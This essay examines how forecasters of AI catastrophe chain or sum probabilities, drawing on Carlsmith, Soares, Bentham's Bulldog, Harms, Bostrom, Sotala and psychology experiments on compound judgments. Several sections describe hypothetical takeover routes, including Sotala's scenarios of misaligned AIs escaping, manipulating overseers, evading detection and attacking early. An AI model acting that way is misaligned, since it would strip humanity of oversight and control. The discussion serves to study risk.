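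Pressure for regulation, one of the possible derailments, has grown, as the authors expected. No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI progress since 2023, but this only removes the risk from the years that have passed. If the risk from those three were spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding them all would now be about 66%, up from 60%. The authors expect the risk to rise as AGI gets closer, so the improvement is probably smaller.

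If someone gives algorithms 95%, fast learning 60%, running costs 40% and chip production 70%, and leaves the other steps unchanged, the total is still just 3.6%, or 6% without the robot step. These guesses are much more generous than the original estimates. To get a much higher total, a forecaster has to argue that more of the steps aren't required, or that success at some of them would nearly guarantee the others.

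The demanding definition also means that a low probability of transformative AGI doesn't rule out drastic changes from AI. AI could take over all AI research and most office work by 2030 and still not count as transformative AGI by 2043 if robots stayed expensive. The forecast is therefore little comfort to someone worried about what AI could do without robots.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve. The definition does not require cheap robots or an hourly price below $25. The table lists these systems as "advanced agents" and shows Carlsmith's probabilities beside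 those that Soares gave in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise, given the ones before | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 100% | 6.4% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 12.8% |
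| Some deployed ones seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 12.8% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.1%, and Soares's to 69%. Most of the gap comes from their estimates of how hard alignment is and whether the damage would grow into a complete loss of human control. If Carlsmith accepted Soares's figures for those two premises, his result would be 27%.

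The premise about incentives, which was given an 80% probability, is that there will be strong incentives to build systems with all three properties when this becomes feasible. Some other kind of AI might be more competitive by then. One critic described the 80% as the chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, which would be far too low for something companies are already doing. Few people would put the premise as low as 80% today, but raising it to 100% only brings the total to 6.4%.

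### Soares's objections and Carlsmith's answers

Soares thinks things go wrong if alignment takes longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable AGI and somebody recklessly deploying one, even if alignment isn't extraordinarily difficult. He expects that time to be short, and he expects the people involved to be under pressure and so to talk themselves into deploying a system that doesn't even look very safe.

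Carlsmith expects researchers to have years of practice with systems capable enough to teach them about the real problem. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems mostly do what developers train them to do. He said he was a little more optimistic than Soares about many things, including timelines, how fast AI improves and how competent governments are. Carlsmith often has serious doubts about premises that Soares puts above 90%, and these doubts add up.

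On the growth of the damage, Soares argues that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He therefore thinks a costly but survivable disaster is unlikely, and that society would fail to act on the warning if one came. His example is COVID-19, which did trillions of dollars of damage without, in his view, leading to serious controls on dangerous biological research. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but points to the strong reactions against nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did much less damage. He thinks an AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that continued the research.

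Carlsmith made one concession, saying that he was considering a higher probability for the complete loss of control, because AI systems that can do a trillion dollars of damage are more likely to be able to take over. This would correct a failure to condition on the earlier steps, the first of the three faults Yudkowsky describes. Raising that probability from 40% to 60% would bring the overall probability to 7.7%.

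They also discussed routes to catastrophe that the six premises miss. Soares mainly had in mind people accidentally deploying a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith added that someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or that people might botch alignment even if it were easy. He doubted that such cases made up close to half of the total risk. Even if they did make up half, the 5.1% would only double to about 10%, so missing routes can't explain most of the gap between 5.1% and 69%.

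It remains open whether some common cause links the premises. Carlsmith agreed that one might, but had trouble finding it, since the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when AGI arrives or how well governments respond. His best candidate was that Yudkowsky might simply be right about AI in general. He therefore suggested a much shorter argument, which asks how likely AGI is by 2070, and then how likely it is that the pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are right about what follows. With Carlsmith's 65% for AGI and, for example, a one-in-five chance that people who expect a 90% chance of doom are right, this alone gives about 12%, so a forecaster who accepts those inputs can't also hold that the total is 5%.

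In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising the two premises at 40% to 56% would alone be enough to double the product of all six, and few people could say with confidence whether 40% or 56% is right.

### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% estimate comes from *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The review lists five things that could prevent this. As in Cappelen and colleagues' argument about survival, any one of them is enough, so catastrophe requires all five to fail.

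| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if the ones above don't | Total if this could not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training produces aligned AI | 70% | 8.6% |
| More sophisticated methods solve alignment | 70% | 8.6% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 6.5% |
| Superintelligent AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 3.2% |

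The total is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. It is most sensitive to the estimates for the two kinds of alignment. If neither kind could work, the total would be 29%. Bentham's Bulldog raised the last number, the chance that AI could defeat humanity, from 70% to 80% after learning that advanced models might soon run on a personal computer. This raised the total by only a third of a percentage point.

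He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy and added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many doubtful claims an argument needs. Harms's *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026) accuses him of all three faults Yudkowsky described. Some of its criticisms would apply whatever numbers he had chosen, while others are disagreements about the numbers.

### Harms's criticisms of the structure

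Harms's first structural complaint is that the list leaves out some routes to disaster. One is deliberate misuse, which Bentham's Bulldog estimates separately at 8%. Even if most AI systems were aligned, a single rogue system might also hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone, or people might gradually lose control to AI systems that outcompete them without any attack. Harms adds that there are probably other dangers nobody has thought of. This criticism is correct, but adding misuse brings the total probability of an AI disaster to at most 10.6%, and Harms gives no numbers for the other routes.

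Harms also argues that the items overlap. The review supports ordinary training partly by noting that developers can read a model's written reasoning and train it in many environments. It then cites much the same techniques as reasons to think more sophisticated methods would work. But that later step assumes ordinary training has already failed, so any remaining hope has to come from something else, such as new inventions or, as the review does mention, help from AI researchers.

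Harms suggests combining the two items into one with a 91% chance of success. This wouldn't change the answer, because 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, but it would make the claim easier to judge. Someone who finds 70% plausible for each item might hesitate to say there is a 91% chance of solving alignment. If they said 70% for the combined item, the total would be 8.6%.

The review's treatment of uncertainty has a similar problem. Bentham's Bulldog knows that several people he respects give much higher estimates, and asks whether he can be confident, at odds of 10 to 1, that the researcher Carl Shulman's 20% is unreasonable. He answers that someone who takes an "outside view" of each step, a general guess that ignores the details, will still get a low total. In a footnote, he imagines a person who finds the details too hard and assigns 50% to each of the five steps, which gives a total of 3.1%.

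That footnote is the clearest error in the review, and it is the one Soares warned Carlsmith about. The 3.1% comes entirely from the number of items. Harms would replace the five items with two: we might not build superintelligence, and if we do, it might turn out fine. A person who answered 50% to both would get 25%.

A better way to take account of Shulman is to average the final estimates. If the odds are exactly 10 to 1 in favor of 2.6% over 20%, the average is 4.2%. A commenter on the review objected that any mistakes in the five estimates were probably correlated. Someone who has been too optimistic about ordinary training has probably been too optimistic about the other safeguards as well, and averaging whole forecasts allows for this.

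Harms's last structural point is that the book claims only that everyone dies *if* anyone builds superintelligence. A ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares are calling for, would prevent the catastrophe without showing that the claim is false. So a chance that nobody builds superintelligence, or that people shut it down after a near miss, isn't evidence against them. Without those two factors, the chance of catastrophe if the world goes ahead whatever happens is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. This is the right figure to compare with the book's near-certainty, and it is still far lower.

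### Harms's criticisms of the numbers

The largest disagreement is about the 70% for ordinary training. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that rewarding good behaviour in enough situations will probably produce an AI that behaves well, and points out that current models are mostly friendly. Harms replies that training on human approval teaches a model to say what people want to hear, and that current models may look friendly only because they are too weak to do much harm. Bentham's Bulldog privately conceded part of this, saying that the models' behaviour reflected a lack of agency more than niceness. Harms had criticised reinforcement learning from human feedback specifically, but a commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog was using the term loosely for all the ordinary methods. Harms checked with Bentham's Bulldog and accepted the correction, which means some of his criticism does not apply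 to Bentham's Bulldog's argument.

Harms calls the 60% estimate for a shutdown "insanely overconfident" because the AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, act together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He borrows a line from Bentham's Bulldog to point out that five steps with an 80% chance each have only about a one-in-three chance of all happening. This is the kind of argument he has been warning against. A disaster bad enough to frighten governments would also be hard to miss and would make cooperation easier, so the five steps are not close to independent.

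Harms's other argument against the 60% is better. Bentham's Bulldog cites Chernobyl as a case where people shut down a technology after a disaster, but many countries kept their nuclear plants and some are still building new ones. Harms thinks governments would be more likely to respond to an AI disaster by closing civilian projects and racing one another with military ones.

In estimating the chance that AI couldn't defeat humanity, Bentham's Bulldog observes that even John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world by intelligence alone. Harms answers that software can copy itself, earn money, recruit people and operate machines. He also objects that a superintelligence that has reached this step has already escaped detection, so it may be able to run experiments and acquire weapons unstopped. This objection is partly about conditioning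 on the earlier steps, but even if AI were certain to win, the total would rise only from 2.6% to 3.2%.

The three large probabilities affect the result far more. If Harms persuaded Bentham's Bulldog to halve his chances for ordinary training, better methods and a shutdown, to 35%, 35% and 30%, his overall estimate would rise from 2.6% to 21%.

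## AI forecasts built on many routes

### Bostrom's five paths to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about intellects that greatly outperform humans in almost every field, contains one of the best-known many-routes arguments about AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of Katja Grace's online guide to the book, lists five paths to superintelligence that Bostrom considered plausible. Programmers might build artificial intelligence. Scientists might scan a human brain in great detail and run a model of it on a computer (whole brain emulation). People might enhance their brains biologically, or connect them to computers. Networks and organisations might also become superintelligent as a whole. Bostrom argued that having several paths makes humanity more likely to reach superintelligence by at least one of them.

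He was right, because adding a route can never make an outcome less likely. But an extra route adds less when the strongest route is already likely to succeed. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of producing superintelligence by some date, the other four routes have a 5% chance each, and all five are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 35%, so the four weaker routes add 15 percentage points. If AI's own chance is 90%, they add only two.

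Bostrom defended AI as the most plausible route, as Brundage (2015) points out in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, so he didn't depend on the weaker ones. Other people disagreed sharply about the value of the alternatives. Bostrom and Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. Brain emulation got 46% among participants at AGI conferences and 0% among the most cited AI researchers.

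As of December 2026, AI is far ahead of the other routes. No emulated brain, implant or genetically enhanced person has done anything comparable to what AI does in software and mathematics. Networks have also advanced, but largely as teams of AI agents, which makes them part of the AI route.

The remaining paths now matter mainly if AI stalls, and their value depends on why it stalls. If today's learning methods prove inadequate, emulation might still work, since Bostrom thought it would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. If computers became scarce, emulation would probably stall too, because it needs enough hardware to run a model of a whole brain. An international ban on superintelligence would presumably cover every path. A forecaster counting the other paths should therefore estimate their chances of success given that AI has stalled, which may be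 much lower than their chances overall.

One possible obstacle would block all five routes. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall because problems become exponentially more complex, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. Bengio thought this could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than we do, are not superintelligent. If he is right, making a brain faster or larger wouldn't help much, whether it is biological or digital. AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures make a wall at the human level look unlikely, at least in mathematics, but there could still be one at a higher level.

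Bostrom's paths also lead into one another. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, his essay in The Conversation from the same year, divides the possibilities differently. Three of its five ways are kinds of AI, in which programmers could borrow principles from the brain, work from mathematical first principles, or use brute computing power to search for a design. The fourth is emulation, and Bostrom expected work on it to contribute to brain-inspired AI before anyone copied a human mind. The fifth is to enhance people biologically, and he thought that smarter people would build superintelligent machines sooner. These links make eventual superintelligence more likely, but most of the paths are ways of reaching AI.

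### Sotala's scenarios of catastrophe

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016) responded to a common objection to arguments about AI risk, that a catastrophe would require a long series of events. Critics say an AI would have to escape its developers' control, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do so before anyone noticed. Sotala replied that such things could happen in several ways, and that people have to block all of them to stay safe.

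Sotala's 2016 post describes four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. In a hardware overhang, powerful computers exist before anyone knows how to write a generally intelligent program, so the first one that works can immediately run in thousands or millions of copies. In a speed explosion, AI systems design faster hardware for themselves, which lets them design the next generation sooner. In an intelligence explosion, they design smarter successors instead. In the fourth, people gradually hand over more of the economy to machines because machines do the work more cheaply.

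Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, extended the approach to other parts of the scenario. An AI might not need to be generally superintelligent if it were good enough at one crucial thing, such as manipulating people, hacking or biological warfare. It might not need to escape either. Its developers could release it to make money, because they were confident it was safe, or because they thought it was the ethical thing to do. Criminals or terrorists could release one for their own reasons. An AI could also be in charge while officially confined, if it advised a company and had been right so often that no employee dared to overrule it.

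Sotala also questioned the usual assumption that a hostile AI would wait until it was sure to win. An AI that expected a rival to move first might attack early despite a slim chance of success, because waiting would lower that chance further. In a scenario called "The wars of the desperate AIs", many badly aligned prototypes reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

These scenarios are a good answer to anyone who thinks that disaster depends on an AI escaping from a laboratory. Companies now build AI agents to act in the outside world, so the commercial route to autonomy needs little defense. The scenarios are a weaker answer to someone who doubts that AI systems will turn against people in the first place. Each scenario requires at least one AI that acts against human interests, and listing more ways for it to gain power doesn't make such an AI more likely to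 exist.

Part of the increase in risk also comes from counting more outcomes as catastrophes. Sotala includes disasters that kill ten million people or more, while Carlsmith's 5% was for nearly all of humanity permanently losing power. A forecaster could consistently assign 5% to Carlsmith's outcome and 20% to a disaster on Sotala's scale. Sotala notes that the two risks are connected, because a smaller disaster could weaken institutions and make a later one worse.

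### Soares's list of things that must go right

Soares reached a high probability of ruin by listing what survival requires, rather than what catastrophe requires. People kept telling him that his catastrophe scenario seemed to depend on many specific things happening. He thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right.

Soares's 2022 list has more than a dozen items in three groups. First, the state of the world has to allow a good outcome. For example, some leading organisation has to know of a workable plan for using AGI and have enough time to carry it out. Second, researchers have to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, and much of this work has to happen before an AGI exists to study. Third, the organisation that builds the AGI has to distinguish real solutions from fake ones under immense pressure, and avoid leaking the technology to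 less careful groups. Soares left out deliberate misuse because he was fairly optimistic about the people involved if they had managed all the rest.

He anticipated an objection. He had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, yet he seemed to be making the reverse mistake by multiplying the chances of many things that must go right and concluding that doom was likely. He granted that the problems were correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. If people can solve one, they can probably solve others. He concluded that listing more problems could never push his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

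The calculation for a strong or weak Trump also applies to Soares's list. Suppose that survival requires 15 successes. There is a 10% chance that humanity turns out to be highly competent, in which case it has a 99% chance of achieving each one. Otherwise, it has a 50% chance at each. Each success on its own has a probability of about 55%, and multiplying 15 of those together gives a survival chance of about 1 in 8,000. The correct answer is 8.6%, nearly all of it from the worlds where humanity is competent.

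The floor is a little lower than Soares implies, because it is the chance that humanity is highly competent multiplied by the chance that competence is enough. If a highly competent humanity had only a 90% chance of each success, its chance of achieving all 15 would be 21%, and the overall chance of survival would be about 2%. In that case, a longer list would lower the estimate further.

Once the model includes the correlation, the length of the list matters much less than the estimate of competence. Soares's main evidence for a low estimate is again COVID-19, when the American government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. One critic replied that the Department of Defense would be more likely to handle a threat from AGI, and that it seems much more competent. Each side offers only an example or two, which is weak evidence for the estimate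 that most affects the result.

Besides competence, the problems have the difficulty of alignment in common. If alignment turned out to be easy, a clumsy organisation in a badly governed world might still succeed. Someone who gives a 10% chance to high competence and an independent 15% chance to easy alignment, and thinks that either would be enough, should put survival at 23.5%. Soares allows that his whole model could be badly wrong, and that brain emulation might arrive before AGI and let humanity avoid the alignment problem. But he puts ruin above 90%, which leaves less than 10% for all of these possibilities combined.

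### How a list of routes inflates a forecast

People rarely commit the reverse multiple-stage fallacy by explicitly adding up probabilities. More often, someone says that the case for an outcome is disjunctive and leaves others to assume a high probability. Writing down the probabilities makes the mistakes easier to find.

Adding the probabilities of several routes gives the chance that at least one happens only if the routes exclude one another. Sotala warns that his do not, since a hardware overhang could help to start a speed explosion, which could help to start an intelligence explosion. If each of these three has a 30% chance, adding them gives 90%. The actual chance of at least one is 66% if they are independent, and 30% if they always happen together.

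Catch-all entries are especially likely to overlap with others. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how the arrival of AGI could go very badly, describes four families of bad outcomes: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, a few people seizing power, and a worldwide shift towards authoritarian countries. It then adds a "hot mess", in which many things go wrong without a single cause. The essay presents this as the most likely form of bad outcome and notes that the families are not mutually exclusive. Anyone who gives the hot mess its own probability and adds it to the other four will count some futures twice.

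When a list of routes is long, a small change in the probability guessed for each one can also greatly change the overall probability. Sotala's 2018 table lists two levels of advantage, nine sources of capability, nine ways to gain autonomy, and a choice between one AI and several. That makes 324 combinations, not counting the table's entry for how capable an AI must be before it turns on people. Sotala assigns them no probabilities, but suppose someone else treated them as independent. The probability that at least one happens would be 28% with a 0.1% chance for each, and 96% with a 1% chance for each.

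A forecaster can also get a high total by counting variants of one route separately. Suppose a forecaster in 2014 thought programmers had a 50% chance of building superintelligent AI by some date. After reading Bostrom's essay, the forecaster might list brain-inspired AI, mathematical AI and brute-force AI as three routes, give each of them 50%, and arrive at 88%. If the original 50% already covered every kind of AI, the total should still be 50%. The three kinds differ, and a forecaster may learn something by considering them one at a time, but should give each new variant only the chance that it works if the others have failed.

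Routes can look short because nobody has written out their steps. Brain emulation, for example, requires sufficiently detailed scanning, software that turns the scans into a working model, and enough hardware to run it. If each step has a 60% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeed, the whole route has about a 22% chance.

The steps matter even more when several routes share them. Suppose an AI could attack humanity by hacking, by spreading a virus or by manipulating people, and each plan requires it to avoid detection while it prepares. If it has a 60% chance of avoiding detection, and each plan then has an independent 50% chance of working, each plan has a 30% chance overall. Someone who treats the three plans as independent will put the chance that at least one works at 66%. The correct figure is 60% × (1 − 0.5³), or 52.5%. With ten such plans the mistaken figure rises to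 97%, but the true chance can't exceed 60% however many plans there are, because they all fail if the AI is detected.

### When no single objection matters

A forecast built on many routes to a conclusion barely changes when one route is ruled out. If ten independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89%, and removing one route lowers it only to 87%. The arithmetic is correct, but it also makes the conclusion very hard to argue against.

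The blogger 1a3orn complained about this in the essay *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*. Gyges endorses the essay in *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026) and concludes from it that having many arguments is not in itself a merit. Another sceptic, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, objects to long lists of claims that are not organised into a single logical argument. That sceptic still puts the chance of doom at 2 to 20%, so someone can think little of the arguments and still take the danger seriously.

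The forecaster Nuño Sempere complains that when somebody gives a reason why AI might not cause a catastrophe, an advocate of the risk case often offers a counterargument, good or bad, and then gives the original doubt no weight. Sempere also suspects a selection effect. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while people who find the idea absurd usually do something else. A newcomer with one objection therefore faces many prepared answers. Newcomers could lose every such debate even if their objections, taken together, were stronger than the answers.

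Defenders of high estimates reply that people have argued both sides of AI risk for so long that the next argument is unlikely to change much. The length of the debate is some reason to doubt that a decisive objection remains undiscovered, but it doesn't show that the existing arguments are independent of one another.

MIRI responds to the related worry that one unnoticed error could affect many arguments at once by saying that the core of its case fits in a tweet: AI is likely to far exceed human ability in science and engineering, nobody is on track to know how to aim it at the intended goals, and AI systems with unintended goals tend to seek control of resources. A short argument does leave less room for unnoticed errors. But the many paths to disaster that MIRI has in mind mostly require all three claims to be true. If someone gives each claim an 80% probability, assuming the earlier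 ones are true, the probability of all three is 51%. Adding more paths that depend on all three can't raise the probability of disaster by this argument above that.

MIRI adds that there are many bad outcomes for every good one. It quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody gets to assume a 50% chance of winning the lottery just because "either you win or you don't". The remark is correct, but it also shows why counting bad outcomes can't establish that they are probable. Gyges likens this counting to the creationist argument that a working protein could never arise because so many possible proteins don't work. That argument would hold only if proteins arose by a random draw, and neither evolution nor AI training is a random draw.

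Some outcomes do have many causes. MIRI's better example is computer security, where complex software tends to fail in dozens of ways that its developers didn't foresee, and an attacker may need only one of them. Likewise, nobody can say what a healthy 30-year-old will eventually die of, but we can still be sure that the person will die. People can be confident in both cases without adding up the causes, because they have seen many programs fail and many people die. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AI, so a forecaster has to rely much more on the routes themselves.

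Many-routes arguments are also stronger when blocking one route opens another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* points out that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted groups would make misuse harder but could help those groups seize power, while distributing it widely would do the reverse. Suppose tight control means a 5% chance of catastrophic misuse and a 20% chance of a power grab, and wide distribution swaps the two figures. If the two dangers are independent under each policy, the chance of at least one is 24% either way. Someone who assumed the lower risk for both dangers would get only about 10%.

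A fair way to test someone who has many arguments for a view is to see how they respond when one fails. Gyges argues that two developments should have made AI doom seem less likely. Early writers feared that an AI in somebody's basement could improve itself until it overpowered humanity, but modern AI needs so much electricity and computing power that perhaps five companies do frontier research. Language models have also turned out to be fairly good at understanding what people want. Because the pessimists haven't changed their position, Gyges infers that they don't base it on evidence.

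That inference goes too far. If a forecaster gives ten independent routes a 20% chance each and then rules out two, the chance that at least one of the other eight succeeds is still 83%. But the two failures should make the forecaster trust the remaining estimates less, especially if the same kind of reasoning produced them. Cutting each of the eight from 20% to 10% lowers the overall chance to 57%.

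## How well people judge chains and alternatives

The multiple-stage fallacy and its reverse are claims about how people misjudge probabilities. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for more than fifty years. Their best-known result is that people usually overestimate the probability of a chain of events, which seems to contradict Yudkowsky.

### Bets on marbles

In an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, people chose which of two events to bet on. One event was drawing a red marble from a bag that was 50% red. Another was drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red (a probability of 0.9⁷, or 48%). The third was drawing red at least once in seven tries, with replacement, from a bag that was 10% red (1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%). *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports that most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single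 draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, which in both cases meant betting on the less likely event. Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) concludes that people's estimates for a compound event stay too close to the probabilities of its parts.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring, which means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. Someone who starts at 90% and lowers it to allow for seven draws stops too soon, and someone who starts at 10% doesn't raise it enough. People do the same with ordinary arithmetic. When high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, their median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

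The bets show the direction of the error more clearly than its size, because a person who preferred the chain may have overrated it by only about two percentage points.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the error would make people too optimistic about plans, which need many things to go right, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which have many parts and can break down if any one fails. But the direction of the error depends on how someone frames the outcome, since anyone who overrates the chance of drawing seven reds in a row should underrate the chance of drawing at least one white. A reader of Soares's list of things that must go right might therefore overrate humanity's chance of survival, while a reader of Cappelen and colleagues' argument, in which four safeguards must all fail, might overrate the chance of destruction. Either reader can avoid the mistake by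 multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

### Missing branches

People also tend to neglect possibilities that nobody has listed for them. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram that shows how events combine through AND and OR gates to produce an outcome. The tree showed why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, and another for "all other problems".

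College students estimated how many of every 100 cases of a car failing to start belonged to each branch of a tree of possible causes. One group of 93 saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. The researchers warned all the groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every cause. If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the missing branches' whole share to "other". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics.

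| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 44% | 22% |

The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, moved about 40% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% and 28% for the two groups of students. The mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing, and the comparison uses only 13 mechanics who saw the full tree.

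In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This result matters more for AI forecasts because it suggests that a forecaster who forgets some routes to an outcome will underestimate the probability of that outcome. Adding an entry for "anything else" helps only a little if the forecaster gives it too low a probability.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* found that people neglected the missing causes mainly because those causes didn't come to mind. Confusion about which category a cause belonged in sometimes made the neglect worse. The study also varied how credible the cover story was, to test whether people had trusted the diagram's makers to include everything important. Credibility did not explain the neglect.

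### Splitting a possibility into parts

The fault-tree experiment showed that people give conflicting estimates when they see different lists. But nobody compared those estimates with a count of real breakdowns, so the longer list might have either corrected or inflated them.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general explanation of such contradictions. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is:

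P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a description into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually raises its support. Suppose exactly one of four things will happen, and each has a support of 2 when named. Any three of them would have a total support of 6 when named separately, but might have only 4 when lumped together as "something else". Someone who judges each of the four against "something else" will then get 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%, every time, and the four answers will add up to 133%.

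Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each for the probability of one outcome. The average was 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the averages add up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so in this case naming an outcome made the estimates worse.

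The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Half of a group of 149 medical students in Toronto estimated a patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay, and the other half estimated the same patient's chance of dying. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People therefore underrate the alternatives when these form a vague group, rather than simply overrating whatever they are asked about.

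Listing more alternatives can also lower the probability people give to the other options. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

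Someone who compares ten named ways for AI to cause a catastrophe with a single entry called "it goes fine" is likely to shift probability towards catastrophe in the same way. Listing ten named safeguards and a single entry for "disaster" would do the opposite. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, which is good advice for AI forecasters too. The doctors' mistake was easy to detect because their probabilities added up to 164% for outcomes that exclude one another. Routes to an AI catastrophe can overlap, so a total above 100% wouldn't necessarily reveal a mistake.

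Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. Edward Wisniewski and colleagues found that people lowered their estimates when the named examples were atypical of the category. A list padded with far-fetched routes might therefore make an outcome seem less likely. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports that people's probability judgments can add up to too little as well as too much, and that even the probabilities they give two opposite outcomes don't always add up to 100%.

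### Tests of forecasts broken into parts

Two recent studies tested whether language models forecast better when they consider a question in parts. Both used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 prompts on 100 questions with four models from 2024 in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). Asking the models to break the event into parts worsened the score by 0.007, asking them to break up the time period improved it by 0.008, and asking them to build an estimate from rough guesses about its components worsened it by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant.

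In a follow-up study that included two early reasoning models, a prompt written by expert human forecasters significantly worsened the score, by 0.023. The prompt instructed the model to think of two or three related statements and estimate the odds of the outcome if each were true, but not to estimate how likely the statements were or the odds of the outcome if they were false. Combining conditional probabilities correctly requires both of those estimates, so this result is not evidence against the chain rule.

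*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with newer models. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. When Gemini 3 Pro was given this material, its score on the main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better).

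The researchers call the improvement significant, but it appeared in 94.4% of their random resamples of the questions, just short of the usual 95% standard. The subquestions also came with extra research, some of it done two days later, which may have helped more than the breakdown did. The whole gain came from better calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The model became slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

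The subquestions only had to be informative about the main question, and Gemini didn't multiply their answers. The study is therefore evidence for thinking about the parts before giving an overall judgment. It provides little evidence about multiplying ten probabilities and accepting the product. Neither study measured how much human forecasters gain from either method.

### How a chain can look too likely and too unlikely

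The marble bets and the multiple-stage fallacy involve different mistakes, so both can be real. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew what was in the bags, and the draws were independent, so they could only get the arithmetic wrong. A forecaster who multiplies gets the arithmetic right but has to estimate the probabilities and may get them wrong.

Suppose a chain has seven independent steps that each have a 90% chance, so the chance that all seven happen is 48%. Someone who judges the chain as a whole might overrate it by starting at 90% and coming down only to 70%. A more cautious person who gives each step 80% and multiplies will underrate it, at 21%.

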